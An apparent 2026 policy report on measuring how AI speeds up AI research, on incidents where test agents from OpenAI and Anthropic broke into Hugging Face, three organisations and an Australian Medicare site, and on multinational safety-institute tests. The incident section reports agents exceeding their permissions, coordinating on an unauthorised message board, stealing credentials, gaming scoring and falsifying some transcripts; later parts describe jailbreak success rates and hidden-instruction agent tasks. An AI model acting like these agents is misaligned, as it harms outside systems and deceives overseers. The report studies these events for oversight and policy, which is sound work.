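None of these shares measures how much faster research is going. If AI does a quarter of the work but people still do the slowest parts, the pace may hardly change. Anthropic has a reason to measure pace because its safety policy includes a threshold for it. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold is met only if the company observes or expects progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and the increase plausibly comes from AI rather than from more computing power or other inputs.

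In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). In September, in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the technical document that accompanies a model), it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times and found no sustained doubling that it could attribute to AI. In the card for another model, Haiku 5.5, it put the speed-up at 1.7 times.

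On 5 November METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), based on eleven weeks' work with Anthropic's internal data. METR concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR got a higher figure than the Haiku card because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

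The estimate relies heavily on Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmark scores into one. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval doesn't account for uncertainty about the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices of analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gives 1.4. METR says the 1.4 figure may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

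A forum user, dprkay (2026), redrew the chart several ways in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a sudden jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also fits the data quite well. The ratio of new to old growth also depends on what is taken as the old rate. dprkay puts the recent trend at 29 points a year, so a ratio of 1.9 implies about 15 points a year before it. Infobae notes METR's warning that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate were 18 points a year, the ratio would drop to 1.6.

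METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Taking the 1.9 at face value, the extra speed is 0.9, and AI's part of it brings the pace to

1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times the old rate. Whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold may therefore depend on how one reads the policy. If AI alone has to double the pace, 1.72 is not enough. If the total has to double and AI has to be a plausible cause, the company is at the line. Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted report, thinks it has already crossed. Anthropic wrote in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of mid-July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already passed the early warning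 threshold.

People with access to much of the same data disagree about a threshold that one company wrote for itself. The public can do little to settle the disagreement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details might show other developers how to go faster.

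### What staff and code can tell

Employees report a much larger effect than the index shows. In informal polls and interviews, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with a previous model. METR regards the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and a gain in one person's productivity does not imply an equal gain for the company. In a review of an earlier Anthropic survey in May, METR (2026) had criticised the sample size and how the questions were framed.

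Even a perfect survey of personal productivity would not show how much overall progress had sped up. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes Anthropic's method of converting one into the other. Anthropic estimated that overall progress would double only if productivity rose about 40-fold, roughly ten times the uplift it had observed. Redwood guesses that speeding up everyone's work about 5-fold would be enough, and its reading of another group's model gives around 8-fold. If the true gain were 12-fold, overall progress would more than double by Redwood's conversion but fall far short of doubling by Anthropic's.

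Counts of code have the same difficulty. Anthropic's contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the code is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. One common formula shows why the answer is sensitive to assumptions. If output is

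(code)^a × (everything else)^(1 − a)

and only the code grows, by a factor of 8, then output grows 2.3 times when a, the weight of code in research, is 0.4, and 1.5 times when it is 0.2. Nobody has measured a. It may also shrink as code gets cheaper and other steps become the bottleneck. The Decoder, a news site, reports that human code review already is one at Anthropic.

An academic experiment tested more directly what agents can do without help. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave frontier agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and the papers' original authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the research questions.

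Two papers are thin evidence, and newer models might do better. The evidence also doesn't contradict OpenAI's claim, since an intern who does well-defined tasks under direction need not be able to answer an open question alone. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR likewise found in November that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. The results of Kirgis and colleagues are hard to reconcile with "leads 26% of the work" only if that phrase is misread as "could do 26% of the research alone".

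### Outside evaluators have conventions too

Two independent tests of OpenAI models in 2026 gave very different numbers depending on choices the testers had to make, which is a reason not to leave all of the measurement to independent testers.

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In a June 2026 post, METR estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how it scored cheating. A model cheats when it gets a passing score without doing the task as intended, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. An evaluator can count such a run as a failure because the model didn't do the work, count it as a success because it met the test's formal conditions, or leave it out. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the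 lowest. If horizons double every four to seven months, the range that the UN panel reports, that gap equals between a year and a half and nearly three years of progress.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve, published two scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same day in September 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working memory. A harness is the software that feeds a model information and carries out its actions. The first score is better for comparing companies because the standard harness is the same for every developer. The second may be a better guide to what the model can do for a customer who has those features. Comparing one company's second score with another's first could misleadingly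 suggest a sudden leap.

These testers at least published the alternatives, so readers can see how much the results depend on the choice. Better tests would not remove the need to choose, and they are becoming harder to build. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, looked at public models later in November and concluded that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

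### Why in-house figures are still worth having

Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can show what AI systems are capable of, but that measuring how much they speed up AI development takes direct evidence from inside a company. METR's higher estimate in November supports this, because it depended on unreleased models and an outsider looking only at public ones would have had to wait for it. Company figures can also appear within weeks of the events they describe.

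Companies' internal data can also be very detailed. OpenAI noticed that researchers were posting fewer requests for help in one of its main technical support channels, and that one team had stopped holding office hours because so few people came. On 7 August, the company confined its Astra model to more secure environments after seeing early signs of critical hacking ability. In the following week, the computing power for Astra-class experiments in the workloads it analysed fell by 59.2%, while the power for other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. As a side effect of the restrictions, most of the computing power they freed seems to have gone to other models. No outside benchmark could have detected this shift, which matters to anyone deciding where to apply caution.

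Variety in measures also has some value, because nobody yet knows which measure best predicts faster progress. If every company had adopted lines of code in 2025, they might all share that measure's flaws. But companies could keep this benefit by all reporting the same set of several measures, instead of each using a different one. At present an outsider can't tell whether two companies differ in their research or only in their definitions. Companies also choose which figures to release, with investors, rivals and regulators in mind.

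### What a common metric would have to fix

Campbell's (2026) *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic believes any developer could use its own data and third-party validation to reproduce Anthropic's index. OpenAI wants shared standards of measurement and thinks governments should require companies to track their progress publicly. Both companies already use tools from Epoch AI. Anthropic took its scale of automation levels, and OpenAI took its list of research activities: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. If both companies used both tools, they could report the level of automation in each activity.

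The companies would still have to agree on how to weight each kind of work. Suppose AI leads 60% of the building work and none of the rest. If the work is weighted by staff hours and building takes up 40% of them, AI leads 24% of research. If it is weighted by the amount of text agents produce and building accounts for 80% of that, the figure is 48%. Staff hours are probably the better choice, because agents produce most text where they are already most useful. The weights should also stay fixed for a few years, as statisticians fix a basket of goods to measure inflation. In the earlier example, fixed weights would have kept the company at 10% when it added its 50 routine checks. Fixed weights also miss new kinds of work that matter, so the companies would need to revise them occasionally and publish results under both the old and new weights for the year of the change.

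Two companies can also apply the same written scale differently, especially if each has its own model do the rating. One easy check would be to have both companies' raters and a few human experts score the same sample of records. If, for example, Anthropic's rater found that AI led 26% of the sample and OpenAI's found 40%, readers would know that a gap of that size between the companies could come from the raters alone. Someone would have to keep the sample confidential, or the companies could write artificial records instead.

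A measure of pace needs its own rules about the baseline period, which models to include and how to treat growth in computing power. For tests of models, the standard should specify how to score cheating and which harness to use, or require results under each option.

Chan and colleagues think no single metric is enough, and they propose a set that covers the consequences of automation as well as its extent. One consequence is a change in the oversight gap, their term for the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Two companies could both reach 50% on an index like Anthropic's, but the gap could be much smaller at the one that reviews the work more carefully. They suggest measuring the gap by recording how researchers spend their time, which high-stakes decisions rely on AI, and how well past reviews caught mistakes, although they rate the last as the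 most laborious.

For information that companies won't publish, one recommendation is that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would conceal which company was ahead, but they require every company to count the same thing. Suggested measures include how companies divide their computing power and how much of their research spending goes on capital instead of staff. These would be sensible places to start, because dollars and chip-hours are much easier to add up across companies than work that AI "leads".

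## The 2026 testing incidents: what each company knew and when others learned of it

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its records and found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. In September the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had taken files from a statistics website for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Neither company intended these incidents. The models were in training or in tests, so most of the evidence was in the companies' own logs, and outsiders depended on the companies to search them and report what they found.

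### Slow to notice, slow to tell

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found out | When it told those affected | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| OpenAI and the Medicare website | 19 June | By 12 August | 10 September | September |
| Anthropic and three organisations | April to July | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July |

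The Hugging Face dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August, and most of the dates in the last row come from Anthropic's account of its own investigation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) takes the Medicare dates from official documents tabled on 23 November.

Meta and Google also had incidents in tests run with Irregular, the contractor Anthropic was working with. A contractor that serves several developers can pass one mistake on to all of them, but it is well placed to notice when their incidents look alike.

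OpenAI took nine days from the start of the Hugging Face attack to discover that its agents were responsible, and told Hugging Face the same day. Anthropic took about three months to notice the earliest of its incidents and three days to tell the organisations. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice and at least another 29 to tell the government.

SMARTmania's *OpenAI varuje před čínskými modely* reports that the agent in the Medicare case was asked to find out how much public money per person went on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. It couldn't find the figures, so it got into a part of the site closed to the public and downloaded internal files and login details. OpenAI says it did not reach patient records. The company reported the breach by email to a public tip-off address, where officials noticed it a day later. About a week earlier, Australia's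 deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI has since apologised and accepted that it should have shared its first findings sooner.

OpenAI had several warnings before the Hugging Face attack. In late May an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to similar activity, and they decided the test could continue. On 5 July staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) admits that the leaders handling that incident did not know about the message board or its importance. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks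 before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others.

Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. The two companies did not compare their findings until 20 July, after another internal alert. Both had found the same stolen login details and the same account on an outside service, and OpenAI's name was in Hugging Face's records. They identified the attacker during that conversation.

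### What the outside review added

On 26 August OpenAI published its 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page joint report (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI could draw on all its logs, staff and systems, and had help from the security company CrowdStrike. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the resources available to METR and Redwood Research.

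The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke at some length with nine of its researchers. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent one another. They could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems. They also could not run the model mainly responsible for the attack, because OpenAI had blocked its own researchers from using it too. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

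OpenAI chose the period under review, 26 June to 13 July, and the investigators agreed to answer seven questions. The review did not cover the warnings in May, the damage to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. It therefore did not check when OpenAI's staff noticed each warning or what they did about it. OpenAI is the only public source for most of those dates.

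Both reports attribute the attack mainly to an internal research model and, to a lesser extent, to GPT-5.6 Sol, and both connect it to test tasks that had no solution. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another were among those 198. The reports differ somewhat on the motive. OpenAI says attempts to look up solutions online were a primary driver, but that many agents kept going because of what they believed about the scoring. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked and were less focused on stealing answers.

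The two reports agree, but this is not strong confirmation because they share most of their evidence. OpenAI collected the data that the outsiders used, and the outsiders' findings informed OpenAI's report. If the data left something out, both reports would probably lack it too. Hugging Face's records are a better check. The company says it cut the agents off on 13 July, which matches the transcripts.

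The outside report added an estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. It also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts. The investigators could not rule out larger changes that they had failed to detect.

They also got better data by pointing out what was missing. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI then gave them 1,196 transcripts from a broader search. Until the third visit, they thought a certain label referred to a phase of the agents' work, but it was the name of an agent that was organising the others. If they had stopped after the first visit, they might have published that mistake.

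The review still had serious weaknesses. There was too much text for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the analysis. This was one of the models involved in the attack, and they could not rule out that its analysis was deliberately deceptive. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty. The investigators also admit that some of their choices took into account the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting outside reviewers. They stand by their conclusions, but reviewers who depend on being invited back have an incentive to soften their criticism.

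The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that in July METR had asked for outside researchers to be able to run the models involved and search the training data for the origin of the behaviour. The August review did neither, so it can describe what the agents did much better than it can explain why training produced agents that would do it.

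### Would a shared record have shown the pattern earlier?

A small shared record of incidents existed before July. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, collected for an assessment in February and March. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, while participating companies contributed only two, anonymously. That assessment, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, and that these would probably become harder to stop within months.

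Anyone who followed the field could have known that agents sometimes broke the rules of their tests. But the public record contained little of what the companies knew privately, and nobody could use it to compare them, because the number of cases from each company mostly reflected how much it published. Of the 24 cases from public documents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post.

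Pooling helps most with rare events. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had got into somebody else's systems, or about one in 23,500. Suppose that rate holds elsewhere and the runs are independent. A company that does 10,000 runs then has a chance of

1 − (1 − 1/23,500)^10,000 = 35%

of having at least one such case. Five companies of that size have an 88% chance between them. The real figures would be lower, since Anthropic's six runs belonged to only three incidents and bad runs evidently come in groups. The companies would also have to read their logs, which is where the greatest difficulty lay in 2026.

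Anthropic's earliest incident took place in April, but nobody had noticed it before 24 July, so it could not have appeared in any shared record until then. A letter from the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, says that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release checks gave no warning of such severe misbehaviour. OpenAI likewise did not learn of the June Medicare breach until August.

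A shared record might have helped more by giving other companies a reason to search. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026) reports that OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its logs. Anthropic began two days later and found all three incidents the day after that. If OpenAI had told other developers about its internal incident on 5 July and Anthropic had reacted just as fast, Anthropic would have found its own cases on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face began. Both companies might then have taken the problem more seriously, knowing that the other had a similar one. This is a guess, though. OpenAI's own teams had not put together what they knew, so the company might not have warned its rivals either.

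### What the dates leave open

The incidents were spread over at least three months, but the disclosures came close together in late July because one company's disclosure prompted another to look for incidents of its own. Lowenstein Sandler concludes that two disclosures in nine days do not establish a pattern across the industry. But a company that has reported nothing is not necessarily safe, since it may not have searched.

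The Medicare dates are good evidence that OpenAI reported slowly, but they do not prove that it meant to hide the breach. An entry in the company's records by 12 August does not show who read it or whether they understood it.

First accounts are also often incomplete. OpenAI's list of affected Australian bodies grew from four to five on 4 October, and both OpenAI and Hugging Face revised their first accounts of July. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such corrections are not failures if they are dated, because readers can then see what each organisation knew at the time.

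California's attorney general sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, he alleges in the complaint that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 occasions on which it lost control of its agents, but had made only 27 public. No court has tested this claim, and not all of the 80 occasions were successful attacks.

### Incident databases and the duty to report

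The two best-known public collections both start from published reports. The OECD's monitor separates incidents, in which an AI system has contributed to harm, from hazards, in which it plausibly could. MIT's tracker takes cases from the separate AI Incident Database and sorts them by type of risk and severity. These collections help show which harms recur, but they can't include incidents that companies keep to themselves. Their dates can also be misleading. The OECD's entry *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), which has an AI-written summary, is dated 1 September, but Anthropic had announced the breaches a month earlier, and the first happened in April.

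The law can require companies to report information they have not published. Under the EU's AI Act, providers of high-risk systems will normally have 15 days to report a serious incident after learning of it. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. But the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and an internal research model like the one behind the Hugging Face attack might not be covered.

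A 15-day limit would have changed only one of the cases in the table. OpenAI would have had to tell the Australian government by 27 August, two weeks earlier than it did. The limit would not have shortened the 54 days before that, or Anthropic's three months. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident also slightly favors companies that don't look for incidents. To shorten the longer delay, a law would also have to require regular searches of test logs.

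Companies have understandable reasons to hesitate before reporting incidents, since anything they report may turn up in a lawsuit and California is asking for up to $2,500 for each violation it can prove. But withholding incidents is legally risky too, because the gap between 80 and 27 is part of the complaint.

Security is another reason, because a detailed account may help attackers and the maker of the faulty software needs time to repair it. OpenAI privately told the maker of one program about a flaw on 6 July, 15 days before publicly disclosing its own part in the attack. OpenAI could presumably have given the basic facts to a confidential register just as quickly.

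Reporting also hurts a company's reputation, because the company that reports most looks the most dangerous, as Anthropic does in METR's list. A reporting duty that applies to every company removes much of this disadvantage, which may be why both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome one. Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that disclosure is currently entirely voluntary.

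Australia has gone furthest towards changing that. On 12 October a parliamentary committee advised the government to place independent experts inside leading AI companies to report on safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). The committee's final report was due at the end of November, according to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. In November ministers also accepted all 18 recommendations from a separate rapid review by the government. They include a new regulator and compulsory reporting by a fixed deadline, though Head Topics reports that the deadline is still unclear. Companies that report promptly can expect some protection from penalties. The government is also considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by AI models. It plans to introduce the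 legislation next year.

Protection for prompt reports makes sense because regulators need the information more than the fines. But it should probably depend on whether the company was checking its logs properly. Otherwise a company could ignore its logs for a year, report whatever it then happened to find and still claim the protection.

National reporting also leaves a gap when an incident crosses borders. In the Medicare case, an American company held the evidence about a breach of an Australian system, and there was no formal route for sharing it with Australia. The United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but that would not have helped Australia.

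### Pausing separately

Both companies slowed some of their work after the incidents, and each decided for itself how to do so. OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind the Hugging Face attack on 25 July, along with models derived from it. It also paused some other training for two weeks, according to Nolan (2026). OpenAI said it tightened its safeguards because of the attack and the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model. In September, it paused training and tests in which its most capable models use tools, until stricter safeguards were ready.

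Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on 23 July, the day it began to search its logs, and paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks. It was responding to the three breaches and to a test by Britain's AI Security Institute. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the Mythos 5 model internet access, and that the model took a series of unauthorised actions there. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that before Anthropic resumed testing, it announced new rules for outside testers and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security.

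Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied in September that the company saw no need for an industry-wide slowdown and pointed out that it had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat. His example suggests that each company can hold back when it finds a problem.

Companies can pause faster separately than together. Anthropic stopped its tests within hours, whereas negotiating a common pause with its rivals could have taken months. The company that knows most about a fault is also best able to decide what to switch off.

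But developers take this kind of precaution where someone has found an incident, which may not be where the risk is greatest. If two developers run equally dangerous tests and only one searches its logs, that one pauses and loses several weeks while the other carries on. A developer can therefore avoid delays by searching less. The pauses were also too different to compare, since one company might stop a single family of models and another might stop a type of test. OpenAI's figures for August showed that computing power freed by restrictions on one model can move to others.

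Anthropic had changed its policy on pausing in February 2026. It had previously promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Under the new policy, it would no longer do so if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Semafor described the change as a way to avoid slowing development. The argument for such a condition is that a careful company that pauses alone may only give the lead to a less careful one. That fear is reasonable, and it also drives the race in the *Strategic Preemption* model.

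At most one company can have a significant lead over all the others. If every developer promised to pause only when it had such a lead, at most one would have to pause, and in a close race none would, however dangerous the work had become. A promise to pause if the others do would avoid this problem, and it is closer to the restraint that Fudenberg and Koh found could last between rivals who watch each other. Either promise depends on knowing what competitors are doing, which no company can learn from its own records.

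The new policy removed an obligation to hold back, but Anthropic still paused some training in the summer when it had a reason to. The company now says it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of AI development. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to admit outside evaluators.

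## Ten governments test the same models together

Governments have gone further than companies in testing models together. In November 2024 nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, whose members run the same tests on the same models and compare the results. The countries are Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK coordinates the network. China is not a member. In December 2025 the network changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name reflects a longer-term emphasis on rigorous, comparable methods, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

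The network has published three joint exercises. The members wanted to know whether separate teams could measure the same thing and get the same answer, and what had gone wrong when they couldn't. They were not trying to judge whether any model was safe.

### A pilot with three sets of scores

In October and November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They used GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes questions the text does not answer. Leading models probably already did too well on both for the scores to mean much, but this didn't matter because the teams were really testing their own methods. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported these results:

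| Team | GSM8K, % correct | SQuAD2.0, F1 score | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 77.5 | Four worked examples, basic instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | No examples, basic instructions |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | No examples, step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |

For GSM8K, all three teams put eight worked examples in the prompt and asked the model to reason step by step. Singapore and the United States used the same eight examples, yet Singapore's first score was 6.5 points lower. The teams shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on answer length and to the software that extracted the final answer. After the correction, the model's apparent error rate in Singapore's test fell from 10.1% to 3.8%, which means the set-up had caused over 60% of the mistakes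 in the first result.

A score of 89.9% looks plausible, and Singapore would have had little reason to question it if nobody else had run the test. Joint testing can therefore expose a mistake even if nobody averages the results, but only if the teams do something differently. If all three had used the same faulty software, they would have got the same wrong score and might have taken their agreement as confirmation.

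The gap on the reading test had a different cause. The American team had spent extra time improving its prompt, and its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 9.4 points above the British one. The team had changed both the instructions and the style of reasoning, so the results don't show how much each change helped. All three scores may be right, because they measure slightly different things, such as how well the model reads with plain instructions and how well it reads when an expert has tuned the prompt.

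Only the American team ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers fourteen languages. The model did best in English and much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. However, all the worked examples in the prompts were in English, which may have put the other languages at a disadvantage. The members thought native speakers could help make such tests fairer.

### Safeguards in ten languages

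The second exercise followed up that idea. Singapore and Japan led the part on languages, and the UK led one on cybersecurity. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gave the first results at the Paris summit in February. The full report on languages came out in June, and Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) republished it as *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

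The members tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), which the full report calls A and B without revealing which is which. They translated prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, producing over 6,000 translations. The full English set had 699 prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking, defined here as using hidden or conflicting instructions to try to make the model break its rules. Some languages had only part of the set.

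Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Australia and Japan repeated the Mandarin and Japanese tests on their own set-ups. A third AI model judged whether each response was acceptable and whether it was a refusal. The institutes then had people who knew the language grade the responses too, and the human verdict counted whenever it differed from the model's. Australia used researchers from five organisations, including a university institute, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

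On average, 85.1% of model A's responses and 73.7% of model B's were acceptable. Both models usually did slightly worse in other languages than in English, but stayed within about 10–15% of their English results. They were weakest at resisting jailbreaks. Japan's team found that hostile instructions worked on one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and on the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English. Korea's team looked at 127 attacks that worked in only one of its two languages, and 98 of them worked in Korean.

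English was not always the safest language, though. On privacy, each model did better in at least one other language, by about 8 points for model A and 14 for model B. The average gap between French and English was only about one point because two larger gaps nearly cancelled out. In French, the models did 6 to 8 points better on one set of privacy questions and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking. A government that saw only the average would wrongly conclude that its French speakers were as well protected as English speakers.

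### Who grades the grader?

The judge disagreed with the human graders on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. The disagreement rate was above 5% in six of the ten languages. These errors can be as large as the differences between languages that the members were trying to measure, so anyone who relied on the judge alone could rank the languages wrongly.

In Japan's tests, the judge accepted many responses that human graders rejected, but it never rejected one they had accepted. Human graders rejected 81 of one model's responses to 400 Japanese prompts, and the judge rejected only 41 of those. For the other model, human graders rejected 30 responses and the judge rejected 11. Using the judge alone would have put the first model's failure rate at about 10% instead of 20%. The Japanese team thinks the judge shows promise for screening, and its rejections do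 seem reliable, but it can't replace human graders when it misses about half of the bad responses.

The most common problem was a response that began with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. One prompt asked whether the user could do a DNA test on a lock of hair from a named man. The model explained what the test required and recommended a lawyer, which the judge accepted but the human grader did not. In Farsi, where refusals often start with an explanation, the judge missed any refusal that did not come at the beginning. Names also affected the judge's decisions. It rejected a ballad about a gunslinger with illegal ammunition when the hero had an Afghan name, but not the English version, where he was called Caleb.

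The human graders were also imperfect. Most languages had only a few graders. Korea's four reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they reread a response. The graders could also see which model had written a response and the judge's assessment of it, which probably made them agree with the judge more often. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in what the models wrote. The rest could come from the graders. For example, the models gave similar accounts in English and French of how to disable copyright protection, but only the French grader found the account detailed enough to be harmful.

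Translation can also change what a prompt tests. Canada's team translated prompts for speakers of Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the responses under Canadian law. T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* is out of copyright in Canada, so a prompt about infringing its copyright no longer made sense. Neither model officially supported Cantonese, and one answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English. In French, one model's response was scored as safe because the model decoded a cipher incorrectly and failed to interpret the request. A model that gets better at a language may therefore look less safe in it, even though nobody has weakened its safeguards.

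In the cybersecurity part, the UK ran Mistral Large on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, and on a French benchmark with 13,000 prompts, making ten attempts at each. Japan and Korea translated material, and members including the United States helped with the analysis. The summary gives no success rates. The analysis was much quicker than in the pilot because the members had agreed on the prompts in advance and used the same British software, Inspect.

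### Agents that could use tools

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents and was the largest so far. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists nine participants, all the members except the United States, but Japan AISI counts ten countries.

Singapore, which co-leads the network's testing work according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, having added Hindi and dropped Cantonese and Malay. France and Kenya contributed tasks. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file or website the agent had to read contained hidden instructions to steal data. A third group made innocent requests that were easy to handle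 unsafely, for example because two people in the address book had the same name. All the tools were simulated, so no real money or data was at risk.

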